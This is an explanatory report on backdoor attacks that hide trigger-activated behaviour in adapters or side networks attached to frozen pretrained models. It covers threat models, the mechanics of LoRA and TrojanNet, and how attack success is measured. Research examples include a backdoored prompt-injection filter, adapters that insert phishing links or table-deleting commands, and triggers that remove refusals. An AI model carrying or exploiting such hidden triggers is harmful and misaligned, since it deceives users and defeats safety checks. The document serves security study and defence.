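# Backdoor attacks that add trainable modules to frozen pretrained neural networks

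## What is a backdoor module, and who could add one to a model?

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. Older research on backdoors covers attacks that alter a model's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A backdoor can also be in a small trained module that someone attaches to a finished model without changing the model's own weights. Such modules are common because training one takes far less computation than retraining the model.

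Suppose a developer runs an application built on a language model and wants to filter out prompt injections, which are inputs written to override the application's instructions. She downloads a small file from a public website. The file turns an open language model into a classifier that labels each prompt as malicious or benign, and it does well when she tests it on a few hundred prompts. But the file's publisher trained the classifier to answer "benign" to any prompt that follows a certain phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can now get any prompt past her filter, and her accuracy tests didn't reveal this. Lelle (2026) built this classifier in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open language model, and a citation of an internet standard as the phrase. It still labelled about 95% of ordinary test prompts correctly.

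The language model in this example is the base model, a pretrained network whose weights are frozen, so training doesn't change them. The downloaded file contains the added module, the term for any trained part attached to the base model. The phrase is the trigger, and the label "benign" is the target output.

Neither the trigger nor the target output has to be simple. In the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string, since researchers have used long text templates, themes and cues that carry over between languages. Target outputs vary as much. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which a module for medical questions recommended one company's drug whenever the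 question involved a basketball player, and a module that translates plain language into database commands produced a command to delete a table.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means putting altered examples into the training data. Lelle took prompts that the dataset marked as injections, added the trigger, changed the label to "benign" and mixed these examples in with the untouched ones. A module that fits all of this data has to learn to label injections "benign" when the trigger is present, along with the original task. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish backdoors from poisoning that works through the training data alone. A backdoor requires the attacker, or someone else, to act during training and again later, by giving the running model an input that contains the trigger.

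### Where a module can sit

An added module can sit beside the base model, inside its layers, or at its input.

A side network is a small separate network that receives the same input as the base model. A further operation combines the two outputs. If f is the base model and g is the side network, the user gets some combination of f(x) and g(x), but f on its own would still give its original output.

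An adapter is a small set of trained weights placed inside the frozen model, where it changes what the layers compute. The classifier in the example is an adapter.

A language model first turns each piece of its input text into a vector. A learned prompt is a set of extra vectors, found by training, that is added to the input along with the vectors of the user's text. These extra vectors need not correspond to any words.

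These terms are used loosely. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model repository, uses "adapter" for any small set of extra parameters trained on top of a pretrained model. Hugging Face's *PEFT* page is narrower. It groups only the methods whose weights the software can inject into a model, and leaves out prompt learning because there is nothing to inject. Here, "adapter" has the narrower sense.

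Nearly all the adapters that people share are of one type, LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of what a network does consists of multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second path next to it:

h = W x + (α/r) B A x

Here h is the output passed on to the next step. Only the matrices A and B are trained. A has r rows and compresses x to r numbers, and B has r columns and expands those numbers to the size of the original output. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that controls how much the added path contributes to h. Chen and colleagues give the same sum without the scaling factor, as Wx + ΔWx.

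The adapter saves weights because A and B are thin. A weight matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 × 4096 = 65,536 weights and B has the same number, so the adapter adds 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. The count grows in proportion to the rank. One of the adapters that Chen and colleagues attacked uses rank 64, which would add 524,288 weights to a matrix of this size, or about 3.1%. These figures are for a single matrix, and Lelle's adapter attaches a pair of thin matrices to each of seven weight matrices in every layer.

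Even so small an addition may have room for a hidden behaviour. Lelle attributes the lack of attention to adapters to an unspoken assumption that they have little such room, and set out to test it. The rank does restrict what the added path can do, since its contribution to each matrix has to pass through r numbers. But the path is added to many matrices in many layers, and "answer benign when this phrase appears" is a simple rule.

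The user can also merge the module by computing (α/r)BA once and adding it to W. The resulting single matrix gives the same outputs, with no separate module left to see.

### Three attackers and what each controls

Whether someone could put a backdoor into such a module depends on what they can access. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers with access to training data, model weights, the release of an adapter, or a commercial fine-tuning service that accepts uploaded data. They mention attacks on the wider software supply chain only as context, but those attacks matter for added modules because an attacker must be able to change more than weights to add a side network.

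A distributor could add a backdoor module, because they hand over a complete model package and can alter both the file and its computation graph, the list of operations that the software carries out between input and output. They can attach a side network and add the operation that combines the two outputs, while leaving every original weight in place. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of open-source AI, describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute base models, and who now influence a meaningful part of what ordinary users can run. A distributor cannot make the altered package identical to the developer's, or hide the extra operations from someone who compares the graph with the published architecture. The attack also fails if the user loads only the original weights from the package into a clean copy of the architecture, because this leaves out the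 side network.

The attacker in the opening example is a publisher who trains an adapter and shares it. Lelle specifies what this attacker can do. The publisher chooses all the training data and the training procedure, can test the result as often as needed before release, and writes the description that users will read. The publisher cannot alter the base model, tamper with the user's other software, or insert text into the user's prompts, so the trigger has to reach the model some other way. If the adapter is used in a filter that reads messages from strangers, the attacker can send a message containing the trigger. But if only the adapter's owner types into it, the attacker has to pick a trigger that the owner will produce unprompted, and a topic such as basketball players works better for this than an odd phrase.

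A data supplier has the least control, because they can alter only the data that someone else, acting in good faith, uses to train an adapter. Goldblum and colleagues explain that this may take little effort, since people who build datasets collect text and images from anonymous sources on the web, where an outsider can leave altered examples. Li and colleagues call access to training data alone the most common assumption in the literature. The data supplier cannot choose the adapter's rank or the length of training, stop the trainer from discarding the altered examples, or check before release whether the backdoor works. A customer of a fine-tuning service has slightly more control, because they can upload data and then query the resulting model.

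The publisher and the data supplier may both use data poisoning, so the terms can be confusing. Chen and colleagues call an attack data poisoning when the victim trains on the altered data, and weight poisoning when the attacker releases a model or adapter that already contains the backdoor, however the backdoor was inserted. By that usage, the publisher in the example commits weight poisoning, using altered data to insert the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also study a publisher who adds a backdoor to somebody else's adapter and re-releases it.

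Careful users sometimes check a download by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one bit changes. Lelle lists this check among the limits on the publisher, since the base weights are public and anyone can verify them. But the base model in the opening example would pass, because the backdoor is in A and B and nobody has altered W. The adapter file has a hash too, but a match confirms only that the user received what the publisher uploaded, because there is no clean original to compare it with. After merging, the weights no longer match the base model's hash, but the same is true after merging an honest adapter, so the mismatch doesn't reveal a backdoor.

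A hash of the base weights also can't reveal a side network added by a distributor. A hash of the whole package would differ from the developer's, but so would the hash of any harmless conversion or compressed copy, and many people run those. Lelle's experiments, for example, used a compressed copy of Qwen from Unsloth, a community account.

### Adapters on public hubs

The publisher's attack depends on people downloading adapters from strangers, which they do on a large scale. Hugging Face reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, but did not say how many of those models are adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs there at "hundreds of thousands", and Lelle gives the same order of magnitude. In a later report quoted by Constellation Research, an analyst firm, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models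 derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Those figures include retrained and compressed models as well as adapters.

Image generation has its own hubs. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained per month on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The figure comes from a case study by Runpod, a vendor, and does not measure how many of those LoRAs were shared. On LibLib, a similar site, users uploaded 261 LoRAs in a month for one older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The most popular LoRAs on such sites are downloaded hundreds of thousands or millions of times. According to *Customization under Fire*, people choose LoRAs by their preview images, titles and community ratings.

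Users of language models can learn somewhat more from documentation, but not much. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. Cards for derived models tended to be shorter than those for their parent models and to rely more on templates and automatic text. Public training data is rarer than model cards. Of 311 LoRA adapters that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only 35 had fully public training data, 221 had no public training data, and 55 used modified public datasets without the code that made the modifications. Outsiders cannot poison a dataset they cannot reach, but users cannot inspect it either. Chen and colleagues add that no organization certifies or vets adapters.

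It is easy to mistake which base model an adapter belongs to. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an audit that searched Hugging Face for adapters by base model and checked a random sample of 40 for each model family. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base model from the one the auditors had specified. Many of these would work well on their proper base, and the audit did not look for backdoors. Still, a user who does not notice that an adapter is for the wrong model is unlikely to notice a backdoor in one that works.

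### Cases outside research

A short search of the web and research preprints found no documented case of someone training an adapter to misbehave on a trigger and releasing it to deceive real users. The search did not cover news archives, so a reported case may exist. Even if there are no reported cases, that is weak evidence of safety. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so someone would have to look for it to find it. Attackers may also not have needed this technique while cruder ones work.

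*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a cruder attack that used two files named as LoRA weights, in a Hugging Face repository in May 2026. The files were in pickle, a Python file format that can carry instructions as well as data. Loading them ran commands on the user's computer, read system files, collected environment variables (where programs often keep passwords) and opened connections to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still public when Ali reported it. The account comes from a single researcher, and the repository's name suggested it was a test.

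This is malicious code. Unlike a trained backdoor, it runs when the file loads, needs no trigger, and attacks the computer without affecting the model's answers. File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, block it, but they can still carry a backdoored adapter because the backdoor consists only of numbers.

Some adapters with trained backdoors are publicly available as demonstrations. Ines2R's *Mistral-7B Backdoor LoRA Adapters*, on Hugging Face, is a set for the open language model Mistral 7B. Ines2R states on the page that the adapters contain a hidden backdoor and are for research. *When LoRA Betrays* presents the same type of attack on image generators, keeping the base model frozen and changing only the adapter's weights.

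## How are attack success and accuracy loss measured?

Researchers usually report a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), which measures how reliably the trigger works, and the accuracy that the model loses on ordinary inputs. They calculate both by running the model on a test set, which contains inputs that were not used in training and whose correct answers are known.

### The formulas

For a classifier, let f be the model under test, x a test input, y its correct label and t the target output. T(x) is the same input with the trigger inserted. Then:

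ASR(f) = (number of inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (number of inputs with y ≠ t)

clean accuracy(f) = (number of inputs with f(x) = y) / (number of all inputs)

The other two measures compare the backdoored model, f₁, with a model that has no backdoor, f₀:

baseline ASR = ASR(f₀)

accuracy loss = clean accuracy(f₀) − clean accuracy(f₁)

The ASR formula leaves out inputs whose correct label is already the target, because a model without a backdoor would normally give them that label too. Lelle's test set has 60 malicious and 56 benign prompts, and the target output is "benign". With the trigger in place, an adapter trained on unaltered data labelled only one of the 60 malicious prompts "benign", so the baseline ASR is 1.7%. If the formula included the 56 benign prompts, and the adapter still labelled them correctly, the ASR would be 57 out of 116, or 49%, even though the adapter has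 no backdoor.

Published formulas differ on this exclusion. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a comparison of backdoors in image classifiers, count over a fully triggered dataset without it. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model without a backdoor would then have an attack success rate of about 10%. Li and colleagues are stricter than the formula above because they also leave out inputs that the model got wrong without the trigger, and so count only answers that the trigger changed. On Lelle's test set, this would remove five more prompts, since the backdoored adapter missed five malicious prompts even without the trigger.

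An ordinary error rate can't replace a baseline measured with the trigger in place, because the trigger's own wording can push a model towards the target. If the trigger for a film-review classifier were "a wonderful film", a classifier with no backdoor might call some bad reviews positive. Lelle's trigger phrase had no such effect. The clean adapter missed five malicious prompts without the phrase and one with it.

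A high ASR can be ambiguous even when the baseline is low. Lelle counts an answer that contains neither label as a success for the attacker, on the grounds that a filter cannot rely on it. Under this rule, a module that only garbled its output on triggered prompts would also have a high ASR.

All these comparisons need a suitable f₀. Lelle used adapters trained the same way but without the altered examples, and Abad and colleagues trained clean models for every combination of dataset and network design. Someone who downloads an adapter usually has neither a matching clean adapter nor the trigger, so they can measure clean accuracy but not accuracy loss or ASR.

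### How much 116 prompts can show

Lelle's clean adapter and the adapter trained with 25 altered examples both had a clean accuracy of 0.957 (111 of 116 correct), so the measured accuracy loss is zero. But one prompt changes the accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, and a filter in use would process far more than 116 prompts. If the test set is a random sample of those prompts, a 95% confidence interval for either adapter's true accuracy runs from about 90% to 98%.

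Because both adapters answered the same prompts, comparing them directly is more precise than this if they tend to make the same mistakes. Even if they agreed on all 116 prompts, the backdoored adapter could still be the only one to fail on as many as 2.5% of prompts in general, at 95% confidence. If one adapter's five mistakes were all on prompts that the other got right, the uncertainty would grow to about 5 points in either direction. So "no accuracy loss" on this test set is compatible with a real loss of a few points.

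Larger test sets reduce the margin of error, but slowly. Li and colleagues measured accuracy for one attack on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, and their models got about 72% right. Each of those scores still has a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points.

The same caution applies to a perfect ASR. Lelle's backdoored adapter let through all 60 triggered malicious prompts. If the backdoor failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

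When Lelle ran the same adapter on 30 triggered inputs for another experiment, the ASR was only 73% (22 out of 30). Lelle attributes the gap to the smaller sample and the single training run. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because if the backdoor worked equally well on both sets, all eight failures would fall among the 30 inputs only about once in 13,000 times. The inputs or the measurement probably differed in some way, and confidence intervals don't account for such differences.

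These intervals also describe only one trained adapter. A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training. In Lelle's experiments, the seed determines which prompts to alter, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. A different seed produces a different adapter, and testing the first adapter on more prompts cannot show how the second would perform.

Lelle's 100% comes from one seed. The same recipe on another small model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave very different results across three seeds. One adapter had an ASR of 27–30%, another 88–97%, and the third 72–90%. Lelle gives ranges because results varied when the same adapter was evaluated again, for the third adapter by 11 prompts out of 60.

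Accuracy also varies with the seed. Three adapters that Lelle trained without altered examples, as controls for a second trigger, scored 94.0%, 95.7% and 96.6%. A researcher who compared one clean adapter with one backdoored adapter could therefore find a loss or gain of two points caused only by the seeds. Averages over three seeds are steadier. On average, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.3% at rank 8 and from 96.6% to 95.4% at rank 32, but rose slightly, from 95.4% to 96.0%, with the second trigger. On Llama, the summary figures fall from 98.0% to 94.8%, although the three backdoored adapters' separate scores average 96.0%. A small loss looks more likely than none, but the test set is too small to confirm it. Abad and colleagues ran each of their experiments five times because a single run is weak evidence about a method.

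### When the output is text

A model that writes free text has no fixed set of labels, so researchers have to decide which responses count as the target output. Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, trained adapters that made language models insert a phishing link, recommend a particular drug or misuse software tools. They used two measures:

keyword matching rate = (triggered responses that contain the attacker's keywords) / (all triggered responses)

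exact matching rate = (triggered responses that contain the attacker's whole text) / (all triggered responses)

The main measure of attack success was the keyword rate, because a phishing link can harm a user whatever sentence surrounds it. Exact matching would miss many responses that contain the link but word the rest differently.

The keyword rate can also overstate success. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues connected a language model to a computer's command line. The trigger was a request to install a common program, and the target output was a command that would fetch and run the attacker's script. In the best result, 99% of responses contained the keyword, but only 86% would run, according to a manual check. For a simpler attack, the figures were 77% and 52%.

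Sometimes a backdoor changes a model's behaviour without producing the output the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues altered training data to try to make models write negatively about a politician. None of the responses about him were negative, but about 70% were positive, compared with at most 0.5% for similar topics. Counting only negative responses gives an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but Li and colleagues count the shift as a success. The shift shows that the models learned to react to the topic, but not that the attacker could control the reaction.

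Other attacks aim to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. For these attacks, researchers often define ASR as 1 minus the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. They usually detect refusals by searching each response for phrases such as "I cannot". This method doesn't check whether the response contains anything harmful, so nonsense counts as a success. Li and colleagues recommend also using a classifier or moderation model to judge the content.

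A refusal-based ASR means little without a baseline. Li and colleagues used 99 harmful prompts and two kinds of trigger to test an attack that merges a backdoored adapter with a clean one. The "before" ASR below is 1 minus the refusal rate before merging.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0–2% | 4–5% | 98–100% | 95–96% |
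| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 98–99% | 9–10% | 1–2% | 90–91% |

Llama's ASR of 95–96% after the attack is no evidence that the attack worked, because the model answered nearly every request beforehand and refused slightly more often afterwards. Qwen's ASR is lower, but its refusals fell from almost every request to about one in ten. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast. The Qwen result still doesn't establish that the change depends on the trigger, because the comparison doesn't include the merged model's refusal rate without the trigger. The merged adapter may have weakened refusals in general.

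Clean accuracy also needs a replacement, because a free-text answer is rarely just right or wrong. One common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Dong and colleagues tested their models on it with five solved examples before each question. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 instructions with those of another model, and asked 30 volunteers to judge responses from clean and backdoored models. A lower MMLU score would suggest broad damage, but a steady score is weaker evidence about the quality of longer answers or performance on the specialised task for which someone downloaded the adapter.

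### What the two numbers leave out

ASR and accuracy loss can both look ideal for the attacker even when the backdoor isn't well hidden. Neither measures the false activation rate, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the target behaviour. Li and colleagues used adapters to make models comply with harmful requests that followed a passage in the style of Shakespeare. With the passage, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 84% of requests and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with 82%. Without it, the 1B model still complied with 78% and the 3B model with none. Only the 3B result looks like a working backdoor, and the 1B model had no safety training to begin with.

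A test of ordinary performance can miss false activation. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B, and the model produced the attacker's malicious script on 100% of both triggered and ordinary inputs. It still scored 100% for following the ordinary instructions, because it could do what the user asked and also add the script. Dong and colleagues checked for false activation in their command-line experiment and found the keyword in none of the responses to 100 unrelated commands. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

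ASR on the exact trigger also doesn't measure how a backdoor responds to slight variations. Writing Lelle's second trigger in capitals cut one adapter's ASR from 82% to 42%, which matters if the attacker has to rely on other people to type it. Other backdoors respond to more than the attacker intended. Two of the Llama adapters learned to respond to "per", the opening letters of the first trigger, and a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" activated them 85–90% of the time. A user could activate such a backdoor by accident. Dong and colleagues tested 100 rewordings of their trigger command, so their figures reflect real use better than a test of one fixed string would.

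Accuracy loss is measured only on the task in the test set, so it doesn't capture any ability a language model with an adapter may lose on other tasks. Overall accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of input. Lelle's clean adapter had an overall accuracy of 95.7%, but all five of its mistakes were malicious prompts it failed to catch, so the filter missed 8.3% of malicious prompts. If a backdoor made the adapter worse at catching a kind of attack that is rare in the test set, overall accuracy would barely change.

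Both numbers can change after the test, because users often train the model further or merge in other adapters. Li and colleagues took their models with the Shakespeare trigger and trained them further on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The ASR of Qwen3 4B Instruct fell from 56% to 6%, while that of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct rose from 82% to 88%. In the untuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, the ASR rose from 96% to 100%, but compliance without the trigger also rose, from 10% to 100%. The trigger no longer made a difference in that model, which someone who remeasured only the ASR would have missed.

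## How does a small network attached beside a frozen classifier work?

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of backdoor with TrojanNet, an attack on image classifiers. The attacker attaches a tiny side network to a finished classifier, then distributes the combined model. The side network receives a few pixels from one fixed spot in the image. On ordinary images it outputs zeros, which leave the classifier's answer unchanged. When the spot contains a trigger, the side network outputs a label that overrides the classifier's answer.

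Tang and colleagues write this as

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x))

Here f is the base model, h is a recogniser that ideally outputs 1 if the image x contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and g supplies the target output. The formula reduces to y = f(x) when h(x) = 0 and to y = g(x) when h(x) = 1. Data poisoning also makes a model learn g and h, but in the same weights as f. TrojanNet keeps them separate, so an attacker can build them once and attach them to many classifiers.

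### The trigger and the side network

The trigger is a 4-by-4 square of black (0) and white (1) pixels that looks like a fragment of a QR code. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, but Tang and colleagues use only the 4,368 with exactly five black pixels. These patterns rarely occur in photographs, and there are enough of them to give every label of most classifiers its own trigger.

A fixed mask copies only the sixteen pixels at the chosen spot. The side network passes them through four layers of eight neurons each and an output layer with one neuron per trigger. Before attaching the network, the attacker deletes the output neurons for triggers they don't need. If the side network receives one value per pixel, this leaves 9,352 trained numbers for a classifier with 1,000 labels (352 in the four layers and 9,000 in the output layer). Tang and colleagues put the side network's size at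 0.01% of VGG16, a widely used image classifier.

The side network performs the functions of both g and h. The position of a high output gives the label, and if no output is high, there is no trigger. This works because TrojanNet's side network ends in sigmoids, which limit each output separately to between 0 and 1, so all of them can be close to zero at once. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so at least one label always gets some probability.

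Tang and colleagues trained the side network on the 4,368 triggers and on patches that were not triggers, including other black-and-white patterns and random pieces of photographs. The target output was 1 at the matching neuron for a trigger and zero at every neuron for any other patch. They call this denoising training, and they increased the share of non-trigger patches as training went on.

Tang and colleagues also call the attack "training-free", but this is true only of the base model. The side network needs training, though the attacker can reuse it because its task doesn't depend on the classifier it will join. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on a newer classifier in *Backdoor in Seconds* and reported a training time of 0.69 hours for each of three datasets. Tang and colleagues report that attaching a finished side network takes a few seconds.

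### Combining the two outputs

A merge layer combines the base model's probabilities, p, with the side network's outputs, s. The simplest way would be a weighted sum, αs + (1 − α)p, with α between 0.5 and 1. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.7 in all their experiments. On a clean image, where s is zero, a plain sum would shrink every probability to 30% of its value, and users would wonder why the classifier had become so unsure. The merge layer therefore divides the sum by a small number τ, the temperature, and applies a softmax:

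y = softmax((αs + (1 − α)p) / τ)

Dividing by τ = 0.1 stretches the differences between labels before the softmax turns them back into probabilities.

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives an image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). If the image is clean, s = (0, 0), and the scores that enter the softmax are 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 2.7 and 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.3. The resulting probabilities are about (0.92, 0.08), close to the originals. If someone stamps the image with the trigger for the second label, and the stamp doesn't change the base model's own output, s = (0, 1) adds 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 to the second score. The scores become 2.7 and 7.3, and the second label gets a probability of about 0.99.

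The side network doesn't have to be certain for this to work. Suppose it outputs c for the target label and zero for the others. The target wins if αc + (1 − α)p_target is greater than (1 − α)p_top, where p_top is the base model's highest probability for any other label. Rearranged, this is

c > ((1 − α)/α) × (p_top − p_target)

The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so any c above (1 − α)/α = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, is enough whatever the base model's answer. In the example, the gap is 0.8, so a c of 0.35 is enough. Tang and colleagues report that the side network's confidence on its triggers was 1.0.

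The temperature works less well when there are many labels, because the softmax gives some probability even to labels the base model ruled out. The values in the table below are calculated from α = 0.7 and τ = 0.1. The middle column assumes the base model is completely certain of its answer. The last column assumes it is completely certain of a label other than the target.

| Number of labels | Highest possible confidence, clean image | Lowest possible confidence in the target, triggered image |
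|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 98% |
| 43 | 32% | 95% |
| 83 | 20% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 52% |
| 1,283 | 1.5% | 46% |

With 1,000 labels, the merged model's confidence would be at most 2% on any clean image and at least 52% on any triggered one. Anyone who looked at the probabilities would notice this, but clean accuracy and ASR would not show it because both depend only on which label has the highest probability. The weakness comes from the published settings rather than the design, since the figures change with τ.

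### Why accuracy barely moves

When the side network's output s is zero, the merge layer multiplies all the base model's probabilities by the same positive number. The softmax preserves their order, so the top class is the same as the base model's. A clean image can get a different prediction only if the side network outputs a nonzero value for it.

The inequality above also shows how large a stray output has to be. It changes the answer only if it exceeds 0.43 times the gap between the winning label and the label it favours. Tang and colleagues count the side network as silent when all its outputs are below 0.0001. Outputs that small can overturn only a near-tie, where the two probabilities differ by less than about 0.00023 (0.0001 divided by 0.43). Apart from near-ties, then,

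accuracy loss ≤ share of clean inputs on which the side network fires

where "fires" means that at least one output reaches 0.0001. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because many stray outputs will be too weak to change the answer, and others will fall on images that the base model got wrong anyway.

Tang and colleagues ran the side network on random patches from the test images, and it did not fire on 99.85% to 99.98% of them in the four image tasks below. The table gives the share of patches on which it fired, next to the measured accuracy loss.

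| Task | Labels, all with a trigger | Accuracy of base model | Patches on which the side network fired | Accuracy loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.0% | 0.02% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 98.2% | 0.05% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 83 | 87.9% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 93.7% | 0.15% | 0.1% | 100% |

The losses fit the bound on all four tasks, but this is only a rough check because the silence test used patches from anywhere in the image, while an attached side network receives only the patch at its fixed spot.

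The paper's text gives an accuracy loss of zero on all four tasks, but its table shows 0.1% on PubFig and ImageNet. The number of labels may explain part of the difference between tasks, since each additional output neuron the attacker keeps can fire by mistake. In a separate test with triggers for one to eight PubFig labels, the loss was 0%. The PubFig figures are also uncertain because the paper gives the number of people in the dataset as 83, 85 and 65 in different places, and an appendix lists only 650 test images, so a single changed answer would move accuracy by 0.15 points.

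An independent test by Guo and colleagues found larger losses in clean accuracy when TrojanNet was attached to a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that divides an image into patches and processes them together. ASR was again 100%. The loss was zero on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but 0.27 points on GTSRB and 0.77 points on ImageNet. If they used the same merge layer, the side network must have fired on at least about 0.77% of the clean ImageNet images, five times the rate that Tang and colleagues measured on random patches. A loss below one point is still small, but the claim of no loss does not seem to hold for every model and dataset.

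The 100% ASR needs less statistical caution than the perfect score on Lelle's 60 prompts, because stamping the trigger overwrites all sixteen pixels that the side network receives. The network's output is therefore the same whatever the rest of the image contains. If that output is above 0.43 and the other outputs are zero, the attack works on every image, so testing a thousand stamped images repeats the same test. This holds only if the pixels reach the model unchanged.

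Tang and colleagues also attached TrojanNet to a spoken-digit recogniser that takes spectrograms as input. In their tests, TrojanNet did better than BadNets and TrojanAttack, which both retrain the model on altered data, and two detectors failed to detect it.

### Position and access

The mask copies pixels from one spot, so a trigger anywhere else has no effect on the side network. On PubFig, Tang and colleagues moved the trigger around the image and found high attack accuracy only near the intended position in the lower right corner. This seriously limits the attack they use as motivation, in which someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign, because the sticker would have to land on exactly the right pixels of the camera image. Even a digital trigger could fail if the image is cropped or resized after the trigger is added.

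Adding a second network, the Trigger Recognizer, greatly enlarged the area in which the attack worked. This network searches the whole image for a trigger and passes what it finds to the side network. However, the distributor then has to hide a second component, which processes the full image rather than sixteen pixels.

The other limit is that only a distributor can add the extra branch TrojanNet requires, although the attack needs neither the training data nor any retraining of the base model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) says that earlier surveys concentrated on altered data and altered weights. It treats altered architectures as a separate class of backdoor, one that can survive even if the user retrains the model on clean data. TrojanNet fits this description only partly, because its branch would survive but the branch's behaviour depends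 on trained weights. A user who reset all the weights to random values and trained the model again would erase that behaviour.

### Later attacks that change the architecture

EDT, the attack that Guo and colleagues propose in *Backdoor in Seconds*, needs no training at all. An image model first converts a picture into embeddings, which are vectors that the later layers work on. In a vision transformer, each patch of the picture gets its own embedding. EDT inserts a lookup table, the codebook, between this first stage and the rest of the model. Each entry for a trigger contains

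- a key, which is the embedding of the trigger patch;
- a location, which says where in the picture to look for it;
- a value, which is the embedding of a complete picture that the base model gives the target label.

The codebook compares the patch at the stored location with the key. If they are similar enough, it replaces the embedding of the whole picture with the stored value, and the later layers process, for example, a picture of a cat that the user never supplied. If z is the picture's own embedding and v the stored one, the later layers receive

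v h(x) + z (1 − h(x))

with h(x) equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is TrojanNet's equation with a constant in place of g, applied in the middle of the model instead of at its output. By this report's terms the codebook is not an added module, since it contains stored vectors and nothing trained.

Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on the vision transformer and on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The accuracy loss on clean pictures depended on the trigger. A plain grey square caused no loss on any of the three datasets. A plain white square lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, 1.88 on GTSRB and 1.21 on ImageNet, because some clean pictures already had a white patch in that location and set off the backdoor. The bound given for TrojanNet also applies here, and the inputs responsible for the loss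 are easy to identify.

EDT also works on models that don't produce labels, because it replaces the picture rather than the answer. BLIP, an image-captioning model, gave triggered pictures the attacker's caption about a cat on a couch, while its scores on clean pictures stayed the same. Triggered pictures also made an image generator produce cats. The codebook can also improve a model's accuracy. Guo and colleagues added entries that map unfamiliar pictures, such as hand-drawn sketches, to the embeddings of familiar ones, and the vision transformer's accuracy on a set of sketches rose from 41.65% to 50.29%. A distributor could advertise this improvement as the reason for the extra component.

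*DeepPayload* (2021) describes how an attacker can reverse-engineer a model already compiled into a phone app and insert a branch with a trigger detector. On real-world samples from 30 users, the backdoor worked 93.5% of the time, with an accuracy loss of at most 1.4% and a delay of under 2 milliseconds. A success rate below 100% is to be expected because these samples vary, unlike TrojanNet's stamped pixels.

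Other attacks build the detector from fixed operations, so it has no weights for retraining to erase. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses a small black-and-white checkerboard as the trigger. The detector computes one value that is large near white pixels and another that is large near black pixels, then multiplies them. The product is large only where white and black occur close together, and the model adds it to the values in one of its later layers. The detector needs a direct connection to the input because the layers in between would alter the trigger in ways the attacker can't predict. Its output must also stay near zero on clean images, or training could adjust the model's weights to cancel it.

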